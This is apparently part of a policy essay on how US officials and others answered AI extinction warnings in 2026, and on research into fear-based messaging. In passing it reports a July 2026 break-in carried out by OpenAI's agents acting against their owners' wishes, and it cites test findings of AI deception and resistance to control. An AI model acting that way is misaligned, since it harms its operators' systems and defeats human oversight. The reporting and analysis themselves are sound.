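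Another Democrat, the party's most senior member on a congressional committee, reacted as the credibility account predicts. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. This is the plainest statement of that view by an official in any of these episodes. Yet the same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly because the committee would save other members' staff the trouble of learning the subject.

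Several Republicans questioned the industry's motives. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that they wanted rules to protect them from competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses asking for regulation had really wanted to keep out competition. Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026) also quotes Ted Budd of North Carolina wondering whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products.

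Cruz had some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules based on requirements it said it already met, while a political fund financed by its president opposed state regulation. But these facts are little evidence against Coxon, who had given up shares in a company weeks away from selling stock to the public. Cruz's suspicion also fits poorly with the AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, since a pause would stop their employers' most valuable work.

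Cruz did not reject regulation either. He was working on an AI bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and he had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" when a television interviewer asked about the warnings. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with calling the danger a hoax but thought the companies should write the first rules. John Curtis of Utah wanted prompt hearings with AI executives, according to Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026).

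Johnson had more power than any of them to decide whether the House acted. He said the fears of extinction were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. In the week after Coxon's post, Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their regular policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

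### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and said he worried that America might lose the AI race. Four days later he wrote on his social network that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and compared it with the investigation into his links with Russia and with his impeachments. He also told technology investors by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

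Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would request rules that could ruin them. Cruz thought regulation would help the largest companies, while Trump thought it would cripple them, but both concluded that they should not take the warnings at face value. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election.

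Trump was hostile to AI regulation long before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have caused his hostility, though it may have changed how he expressed it. He chose to answer the larger claim, a takeover by robots, which is easier to ridicule than a break-in that OpenAI had admitted.

The president's staff disagreed about regulation, according to reporting by *The Atlantic* that Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarises. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way. The account came from unnamed insiders, and none of the three had announced a policy that differed from the president's.

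Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the European Commission called for global AI rules before Trump's meeting that month with Xi Jinping, China's president. The call was politically easier for European officials than it would have been for American ones, because the European Union already had an AI law and an office to enforce it.

### What a 10 per cent chance meant

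AI researchers call a personal estimate like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for "probability of doom." It expresses how strongly someone believes that doom will happen, given the evidence and arguments they find persuasive. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, because there are none.

Such a number is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it can vary widely. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying the three gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. A colleague with the same evidence might reasonably halve the first two figures and get 2.5 per cent.

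People outside the field are used to percentages that describe measured dangers. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would assume that engineers had found a serious fault. An AI researcher who says 10 per cent may instead mean that nobody understands the technology well enough to be confident that it is safe.

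That explanation isn't very reassuring, though. An aviation regulator would not approve an aircraft just because its maker was unsure whether it would crash, and Hubinger had also said that his company had no plan for controlling what it might build. If his figure is right, the expected loss is more than 800 million lives, whether the 10 per cent comes from ignorance or from measurement. The source of the number matters more for choosing a remedy. A known fault needs repair, but research and testing can reduce ignorance, which is a reason to fund them and perhaps to wait for the results.

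So listeners who heard a safety alarm understood the practical point, even if they thought the figure was firmer than it was. The anonymous Democrat made a different mistake by calling the warning a prediction, because someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance thinks humanity will probably survive.

In 1976 David Sencer and Theodore Cooper thought it unprofessional to put a number on the chance of a swine flu pandemic, and the health secretary supplied his own figure of a million deaths. Hubinger gave a number but not the reasoning behind it, so an official could not tell which assumption to question or what new evidence would raise or lower the estimate. A percentage and a date without reasoning are more useful than "unknown", but an official who doubts them can do little except decide whether to trust the person who gave them.

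### Why this warning spread

The idea was already familiar. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". The 2023 statement had brought the word "extinction" to every government's attention. Coxon's "kill us all" was blunter, and blunt words spread easily online, but Congress had heard numbers as high as Hubinger's for years without reacting like this.

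The source of the warnings was more unusual. Coxon's warning had cost him his shares. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, where he studied the problem he said the company had not solved. Axios reports that the story grew much bigger after Hubinger backed Coxon.

García Martínez had cited similar sacrifices in reply to British politicians who suspected the industry of hype. In Washington, the argument was less persuasive to people who were already suspicious. Some of them saw Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

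Legislators had begun responding to the July break-in before either man spoke. Sanders's office cited it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. The same day, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act with voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their own bill to test advanced AI, wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the threat to computer systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the extinction warnings also revived interest in several older bills.

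The approaching election gave politicians a reason to speak about AI. Voters were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 rushed to publish AI plans. But the election also made it easy to promise action in 2027 instead, because the House had only four working days left before a six-week recess.

The order of events suggests that the break-in prompted the first bills and that the insiders' posts led many more politicians to get involved. It cannot show how Congress would have responded to the same posts in a year without a break-in or an election.

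### What had followed by early December

Sanders held his private briefing for senators on 16 September. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, it was to be an hour with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July break-in. No AI company was due to speak. In 2023, by contrast, the Senate had used its AI forums to ask technology executives which rules they could accept.

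Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill on 23 September, when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as "as-yet unnumbered". Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, so MeriTalk's report that Sanders had introduced the bill on 3 September was premature. His own office called it "forthcoming" that day. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

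More politicians supported a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject. Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and so did Ben Ray Luján (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, John Hickenlooper raised the idea in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote of systems advancing "beyond our ability to control them" and did not mention extinction. He also told his colleagues that they had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election.

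Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, responded with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The plan was still a campaign promise to fellow senators.

House committees planned hearings on other subjects. One subcommittee scheduled a hearing for 1 December on how AI was improving American lives (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Three other committees planned to question Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, about export controls the same day (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

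California acted sooner. In September its governor ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable. The lawsuit concerns harm that had already happened, so a judge did not have to accept any estimate of extinction risk.

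| Date in 2026 | Response | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Private Senate briefing | Acknowledgement |
| 18 September | California speeds up its oversight law | Follow-through on an earlier commitment |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill | Proposed commitment |
| September to November | Senators propose special committees | Proposed commitment |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Commitment by a state, prompted by the break-in |
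| 1 December | House hearing on AI's benefits | None of the three |

By late November, Senate Democrats were still discussing AI safeguards as work for the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills still pending then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to have as many as 56 seats in the Senate, but most legislation needs 60 votes there, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

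## Whether resemblance to religion is a reason to disbelieve a warning

Critics of climate and AI warnings sometimes say that the people who issue them belong to a kind of religion. Unlike the charges of hoax and profit-seeking that politicians made in Washington, this criticism allows that those people may be sincere. The critics mean that people can sincerely believe in a coming catastrophe for reasons unrelated to evidence.

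### From Eden to the apocalypse cult

The novelist Michael Crichton (2003), in *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club*, called environmentalism "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He matched its beliefs with Jewish and Christian ones, with unspoiled nature as Eden, pollution as the fall, the coming climate disaster as judgement day, and sustainability as salvation. He thought people who give up religion in one form take it up in another.

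Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and hope for a purified body to live in it. He found all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by copying their minds into machines.

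Geraci studied the hope of salvation through AI, not the fear of extinction, and he did not treat its resemblance to religion as proof of error. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that such beliefs influence funding and public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", and that people should therefore discuss them openly.

In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) based this conclusion on Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted AI terms in brackets. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc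 Andreessen says he wrote*.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage story that religious and AI predictions share. A corrupt world receives a prophecy, suffers trials and is nearly destroyed, then an intervention saves it and a utopia follows. Thelot concludes that these similarities make the AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy".

Warnings about AI resemble religion less closely than they seem to. Thelot's comparison combines the enthusiasts' hope of utopia with the pessimists' fear of extinction, but many people hold only one of these beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, was not promising utopia. Andreessen, in brackets, equates the believers' "new, purified world" with a ban on AI, which is a more modest goal than paradise.

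The same story fits real dangers. Thelot's example of a last-minute intervention is scientists diverting an asteroid, and astronomers do search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The Year 2000 problem also fit the story, with bad old code, a man warning of doomsday, a fixed date and a group of specialists who could save everyone, but the fault in the code was real.

Critics can call optimists religious just as easily. Andreessen promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses "the cult of AI" to describe the billionaires who are building the technology and expect it to solve all of humanity's problems. If sounding religious made a prediction false, the predictions that AI will kill everyone and that it will save everyone would both be false.

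### The record of failed predictions

Critics can make a better argument from past false alarms. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. Crichton adds failed secular predictions, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast that 60 million Americans would starve in the 1980s. Andreessen points out that new technologies from electric lighting to the internet have set off panics.

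How much past failed predictions prove depends on which of them are comparable to the current warning. Most of the dates on Thelot's list come from religious traditions, so their failure shows that scripture is a poor way to predict when the world will end. Reasoning from the behaviour of computer systems is a different method. Warnings from technical specialists have a mixed record. The swine flu pandemic they warned of in 1976 never came, but the respiratory pandemic that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of in September 2019 began within months. These warnings are imperfect comparisons too, because neither was about extinction.

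Andreessen's list of panics also cannot show how often warnings about new technology are wrong, because it includes only false alarms. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, why those people are missing from the archive of panics that Andreessen recommends.

No one would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures whether such predictions were always wrong or right one time in ten. The record therefore cannot show which of these is true.

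This argument depends on how to treat one's own survival as evidence, which philosophers dispute, and it gives no positive reason to believe a warning. It also doesn't apply to forecasts of disasters that many people would survive, such as the famine Ehrlich predicted. Smaller disasters and near misses leave witnesses, so they are a better guide to the danger than the absence of extinction.

Most of the people on Thelot's list were also certain, whereas Hubinger was not. If experts correctly gave each of ten independent catastrophes a 10 per cent chance, the chance that none would happen is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. It would therefore be unremarkable if none of them happened, even though every warning was sound.

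A warning can seem wrong because people heeded it and prevented the harm, which is known as the preparedness paradox. In the Bible, for example, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, its people repent, and the city survives. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, observes that both religious and AI predictions tend to be conditional. Believers will be spared if they are faithful, and humanity will survive if developers give AI the right values. The paradox cannot excuse a failed prediction that set a date without conditions.

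The record still justifies some suspicion. People have told stories about the end of the world in safe times and dangerous ones, so the existence of another such story is very weak evidence of danger. An official should ask how the catastrophe would happen before giving the warning much weight.

### What a believer's motives can show

Crichton thought that environmentalists were looking for meaning in their lives. Thelot reads AI warnings as expressing "repressed ancient anxieties". Johnson suggests that predictions of doom can be comforting because they confirm the power of God for some Christians and of the technology for some AI developers.

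A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Someone who would predict disaster regardless of the evidence gives them no information by predicting it. Gary North seems to have been close to this kind of speaker, and a sensible listener would have given his certainty about Y2K no weight. But North's enthusiasm was not evidence that the computers were safe either, so it gave listeners no reason to change their estimate of the risk.

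The motive behind a warning stops mattering once people can check the reasons for themselves. When Swedish engineers set their reactor's clocks forward to 2000, the computers shut it down, and the result would have been the same if North had set the clocks. Motives matter more for Hubinger's estimate, which listeners had to take on trust. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters assumed the people who make AI must know best. His complaint is fair, since knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to humanity.

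Andreessen suspects that AI developers who warn about the technology are showing off. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." This could explain why executives warn about AI while continuing to develop it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a different explanation, that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast. Either explanation could be true, but neither establishes how dangerous AI is. Andreessen also invests in technology companies, so anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's motives should discount his reassurance too.

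### Can anything count against the warning?

Crichton compares environmentalists to a man on the pavement whose placard announces the end of the world. When the day passes, the man changes the date. Andreessen asks about AI risk, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near.

These are good questions, and the warnings in earlier episodes differ in how well they answer them.

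| Warning | What would count against it | Did those giving the warning say so? |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | A system works normally with its clock set to 2000 | Yes |
| Swine flu, 1976 | No second outbreak by an agreed date | No |
| Shutdown of the Atlantic circulation | The flow stays above about 10 million cubic metres a second | Partly, as a threshold for 2100 |
| AI extinction, 2023 statement and Hubinger's estimate | Nothing specified | No |

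Crichton was wrong to treat climate science like the placard man's warning. He said the evidence for global warming was far weaker than its supporters admitted, but climate modellers had published predictions that anyone could check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later examined 17 projections published since 1970 and found that all had predicted warming and ten matched the observed rate. Crichton also misjudged the evidence on second-hand smoke. He told the same audience that it had never been a health hazard to anyone. Three years later, the US Surgeon General concluded that it causes heart disease and lung cancer.

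AI warnings do worse on this test. Waiting to see whether a prediction of extinction fails means accepting the risk in the meantime. But the prediction depends on earlier developments that researchers can test for, such as AI systems deceiving people or resisting control. Amodei thinks an older theory, that training would inevitably make powerful systems seek power, relied on a hidden assumption that each system pursues a single narrow goal. He says his company's researchers have found models to be far more complicated. He therefore rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, but still worries about deception and other strange behaviour seen in tests.

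At least one believer has thus revised their version of the warning in response to evidence, which Crichton's placard man does not do. Amodei also says that an honest search for evidence must be able to turn up "a lack of danger", but he does not specify which result would persuade him. An advocate could, for example, say that their risk estimate would fall if more capable models proved easier to control in tests chosen in advance.

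Andreessen offers reassurance, but he doesn't say what would change his mind either. Jacobs accuses him of shouting "cult" instead of answering whether AI will kill everyone. That is slightly unfair, because Andreessen does give one argument. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that people control it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, but it shows that software can pursue something its owners did not want without being alive.

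### Does the label work on officials?

Comparing a warning to religion is useful to an official because it explains why people believe the warning without requiring the official to say which part of it is wrong. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made this comparison in June 2025. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* reported the attack alongside Sacks's response to a forecast that unemployment could reach 20 per cent within a few years. A forecast that gives a number and a period is not prophetic. Sacks also argued that AI can replace parts of a job more easily than the whole of it.

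Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks later blamed public hostility to AI on a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks describing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". This accusation of cynicism is hard to reconcile with the talk of a cult, since cult members believe what they preach. Andreessen had tried to combine the two accusations by comparing AI warnings with the campaign for Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban.

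Sacks's use of the label shows that it reached the White House, but not that it changed anyone's mind there. Crichton's speech also reached the White House in December 2003, when a private citizen, Brian Mannix, sent it to the budget office as a comment on proposed rules for scientific peer review. Nothing in the filing indicates that officials changed the rules because of it. Senator James Inhofe invited Crichton to testify to his committee in 2005, but Inhofe had already suggested, two months before the speech, that global warming was a hoax.

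By September 2026, Republicans had heard such labels for more than a year. Yet more than a dozen told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The senators who dismissed the warnings to Raw Story that month suspected companies of seeking profit and did not accuse them of religious belief.

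Amodei thinks the language did harm. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using words "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur, or at least attacking people instead of their arguments. Amodei doesn't name any official who was put off by the language. Later in his own essay, he gives a simpler reason for the resistance to regulation, which is that companies could make trillions of dollars a year from AI.

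The label may still discourage people from raising the subject. Maréchal says that policy specialists avoid discussing the stranger beliefs of AI's builders because they seem too bizarre for polite company in Washington or Brussels. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees similarly feared looking like a "doomsday prepper". Such embarrassment would be hard to detect because it prevents meetings from happening. But none of these accounts identifies an official who accepted a warning and then abandoned it after hearing it called a cult.

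### When religious leaders give the warning

Religious leaders have also endorsed scientific warnings. Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter to the Catholic Church on the environment, that "doomsday predictions can no longer be met with irony or disdain". He relied on scientists for the facts about climate change and added a moral argument about what people owe the poor and later generations.

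The pope's authority did not easily sway people who already disagreed with him. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, said he did not get economic policy "from my bishops or my cardinal or my pope". Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the pope's letter and found that conservative Catholics who knew about it tended to regard him as less credible on climate change. They studied the public, not officials, but Bush's answer suggests that a politician can respond the same way.

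In January 2025 the Vatican warned that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of humanity. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told his cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution and because AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and work. In January 2026 he warned about technology that imitates human voices, faces and relationships. His concerns are mostly about present harms, on which a religious leader can speak with some authority. Neither a pope's support nor the comparison with a cult would change the technical case for Hubinger's estimate.

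A messenger the official already trusts might have more influence. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter about AI. They supported rapidly developing useful tools but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knew how to control. They praised his leadership and had the access and shared outlook that Meyer associates with successful warnings, but sixteen months later Trump called the danger a hoax.

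## What experiments and interviews show about dire messages

Dario Amodei and others say apocalyptic language puts officials off. The episodes alone cannot settle whether they are right, because no government received the same warning both with and without such language. Experiments allow that comparison by randomly assigning people to read different versions, but most participants are members of the public. Researchers can interview officials themselves, but the answers show what officials think of the language rather than how it affects them.

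### What policy people say about language

Nathan and Hyams found their sixteen interviewees through trusted contacts, who suggested others, and spoke to each for thirty to eighty minutes in late 2019 and 2020. The interviewee who thought risk officials would find talk of global catastrophe "too far out" had raised the dangers of highly capable AI with decision-makers. The one who feared looking like a "doomsday prepper" had left government for a non-governmental organisation. Both knew the audience, but people who struggle to get attention may blame their wording when the audience is just busy. The second interviewee also said lawmakers were busy, comparing them to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing.

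Bland wording can also fail. A United Nations specialist in health security told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", a term with no standard definition, the treasury asks what it means and what return it will get.

Another interviewee persuaded a senior congressional aide that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. He then helped the aide change a small piece of wording in a directive so that significant money would go to research on the ethics of the subject. He said the member of Congress "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues", but convincing the aide was enough to secure the commitment without frightening a politician.

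Manjana Milkoreit surveyed international climate negotiators in 2018 and found that they knew little about tipping points. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues note in *Missing the (Tipping) Point* that policymakers in those surveys worried most about changes being irreversible, which scientists can explain without metaphor.

After their workshops with British officials, Macneill and colleagues held focus groups with 29 Met Office staff, from climate scientists to administrators. One participant called "collapse" a "very emotionally charged word", and another found it alarmist. A third thought such words were probably right if the message was that something bad would happen. The scientific definition they discussed, "a very weak state", was much less dramatic. Only one of eight small groups matched it with the dictionary definition of collapse, a sudden fall. Officials who hear the word may therefore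 imagine something faster and more complete than the scientist meant.

### Fear works better with a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 127 papers, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.29. This means the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

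Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people how to avoid the harm. In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria, including only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's confidence that they could deal with it. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.

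The two reviews disagree about whether fear works by itself, but both give a reason to pair it with a remedy. Many of the experiments concerned health, where the remedy is often something one person can do, such as booking a test. Few newspaper readers can do anything comparable about an ice sheet or a powerful AI system. A minister sometimes can, so a frightening message might work better on ministers than on the public if it names a decision that ministers can make.

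### Gloomy messages about the climate

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) gives the best-known reason to expect dire messages to backfire. Many people believe the world is basically just. A warning that innocent people will suffer terribly from climate change threatens that belief, and doubting the science is one way to protect it. Feinberg and Willer gave 97 Berkeley students articles on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the apocalyptic ending.

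In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer prompted 45 people to think of the world as either just or unjust, then showed them frightening videos about global warming. Those prompted to see the world as just were more sceptical afterwards. The explanation is plausible, but the samples are very small. Dividing 97 students by both the article they read and the strength of their beliefs leaves so few in each group that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

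A far larger experiment found no general backfire of this kind. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was meant to arouse negative emotions about climate change, while a control group read a passage of literature. On average, the negative material reduced neither belief in climate change nor support for climate policy. It also increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest gain of the eleven.

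Sharing takes little effort, so Vlasceanu and colleagues also offered participants up to eight pages of tedious number-checking and paid to plant a tree for each page completed. People who had seen the gloomy material appeared to complete fewer pages than the control group. Fatigue may partly explain this, because the exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, but some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time.

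Effects varied with people's initial belief in climate change. The gloomy material seemed to reduce support for climate policy among those whose belief ranged from very low to moderate, but it made even people who generally did not believe in climate change more willing to share information about it. An alarming post can therefore spread widely while reducing support for climate policy among the people a campaigner most needs to persuade. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it worked for almost everyone, from sceptics to firm believers.

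A single alarming word seems to matter much less. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, while others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The plain message substantially reduced misperceptions (an effect of 0.47) but barely increased worry (0.05). The version with "crisis" worked equally well. Newspapers that adopt the word and critics who object to it may both overestimate its effect.

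Messages about tipping points have had similarly modest effects. Nadeau and colleagues asked 851 Norwegian adults how concerned they were about climate change, then gave them a two- to three-minute text to read. Half read about tipping points and half about climate change in general. Average concern rose by 0.09 points on a five-point scale in the tipping-point group and did not rise in the other. The reported effect size of 0.14 is small, and about half of the underlying gap between the groups existed before the reading.

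Concern grew most among Norwegians who were already concerned. Only 13 per cent of the sample could beforehand give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point, so many people may have learned too little from one short text to change their minds.

In a smaller German experiment, which Nadeau and colleagues compare with their own, participants who read about abrupt warming thought abrupt changes were more likely than those who read about gradual warming did. But they did not find climate change more threatening overall, and they felt just as able to help. Both groups pledged about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to environmental organisations than people who had read nothing. The experiment supports Kopp and colleagues' doubt that the phrase "tipping point" moves people much, but it gives no sign that the phrase paralyses them.

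### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Specialists interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were already worried that stories of superintelligence drew attention away from pressing problems. One said that vivid thought experiments make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

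*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who call extinction talk a distraction need to show both that attention has moved away from present harms and that such talk caused the move. If they blame it for the surge of investment in AI, for example, they have to rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and also made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people, especially if the speaker plays down current harms.

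*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings that AI threatens humanity distract the public from its present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

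The extinction headlines did what a campaigner would want. They raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi measured those ratings in three ways and repeated each measurement in June:

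| Rating of AI's present harms | Change after extinction headlines, first test | Change in the June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May looks like distraction, and it did not recur in June. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if none of the effects were real, about three would have passed the usual significance test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). After they corrected for this, the only clearly significant change in the table was the rise of 0.18, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

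The estimated effect on seriousness in the June experiment was +0.11 points, with a reported uncertainty that runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least immediately after reading, but a small one remains possible.

Governments can become distracted in a way that individuals do not. A committee that spends its only hearing on extinction has no time for deepfakes, even if each member can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

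Britain offers some support for that concern, since its renamed AI Security Institute left bias out of its work but kept working on extreme risks. But ministers might have had political reasons for that choice, and the European Union's AI Act dealt with both kinds of harm. To find out whether such warnings displaced other work, researchers would need records of how officials divided their time and money before and after the warnings.

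### Why extinction came last in a survey

People can believe that AI might cause extinction without finding that a good reason to sign a petition. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would lead Americans to take political action. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people fifteen sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen about AI on six themes, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set.

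Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the prospect of mass death cannot fully explain why extinction scored poorly. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a loss of control over software.

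This method only ranks messages against each other, so the one that comes last may still persuade people. The results also depend on how each message is written. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid extinction messages because they dislike thinking about their own death, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI.

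The researchers work in advocacy and want campaigns to begin with everyday harms, but they also believe that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious wish for it to come last. They hope that public anger over narrow harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, including independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that legislators might pass only smaller measures, such as parental controls.

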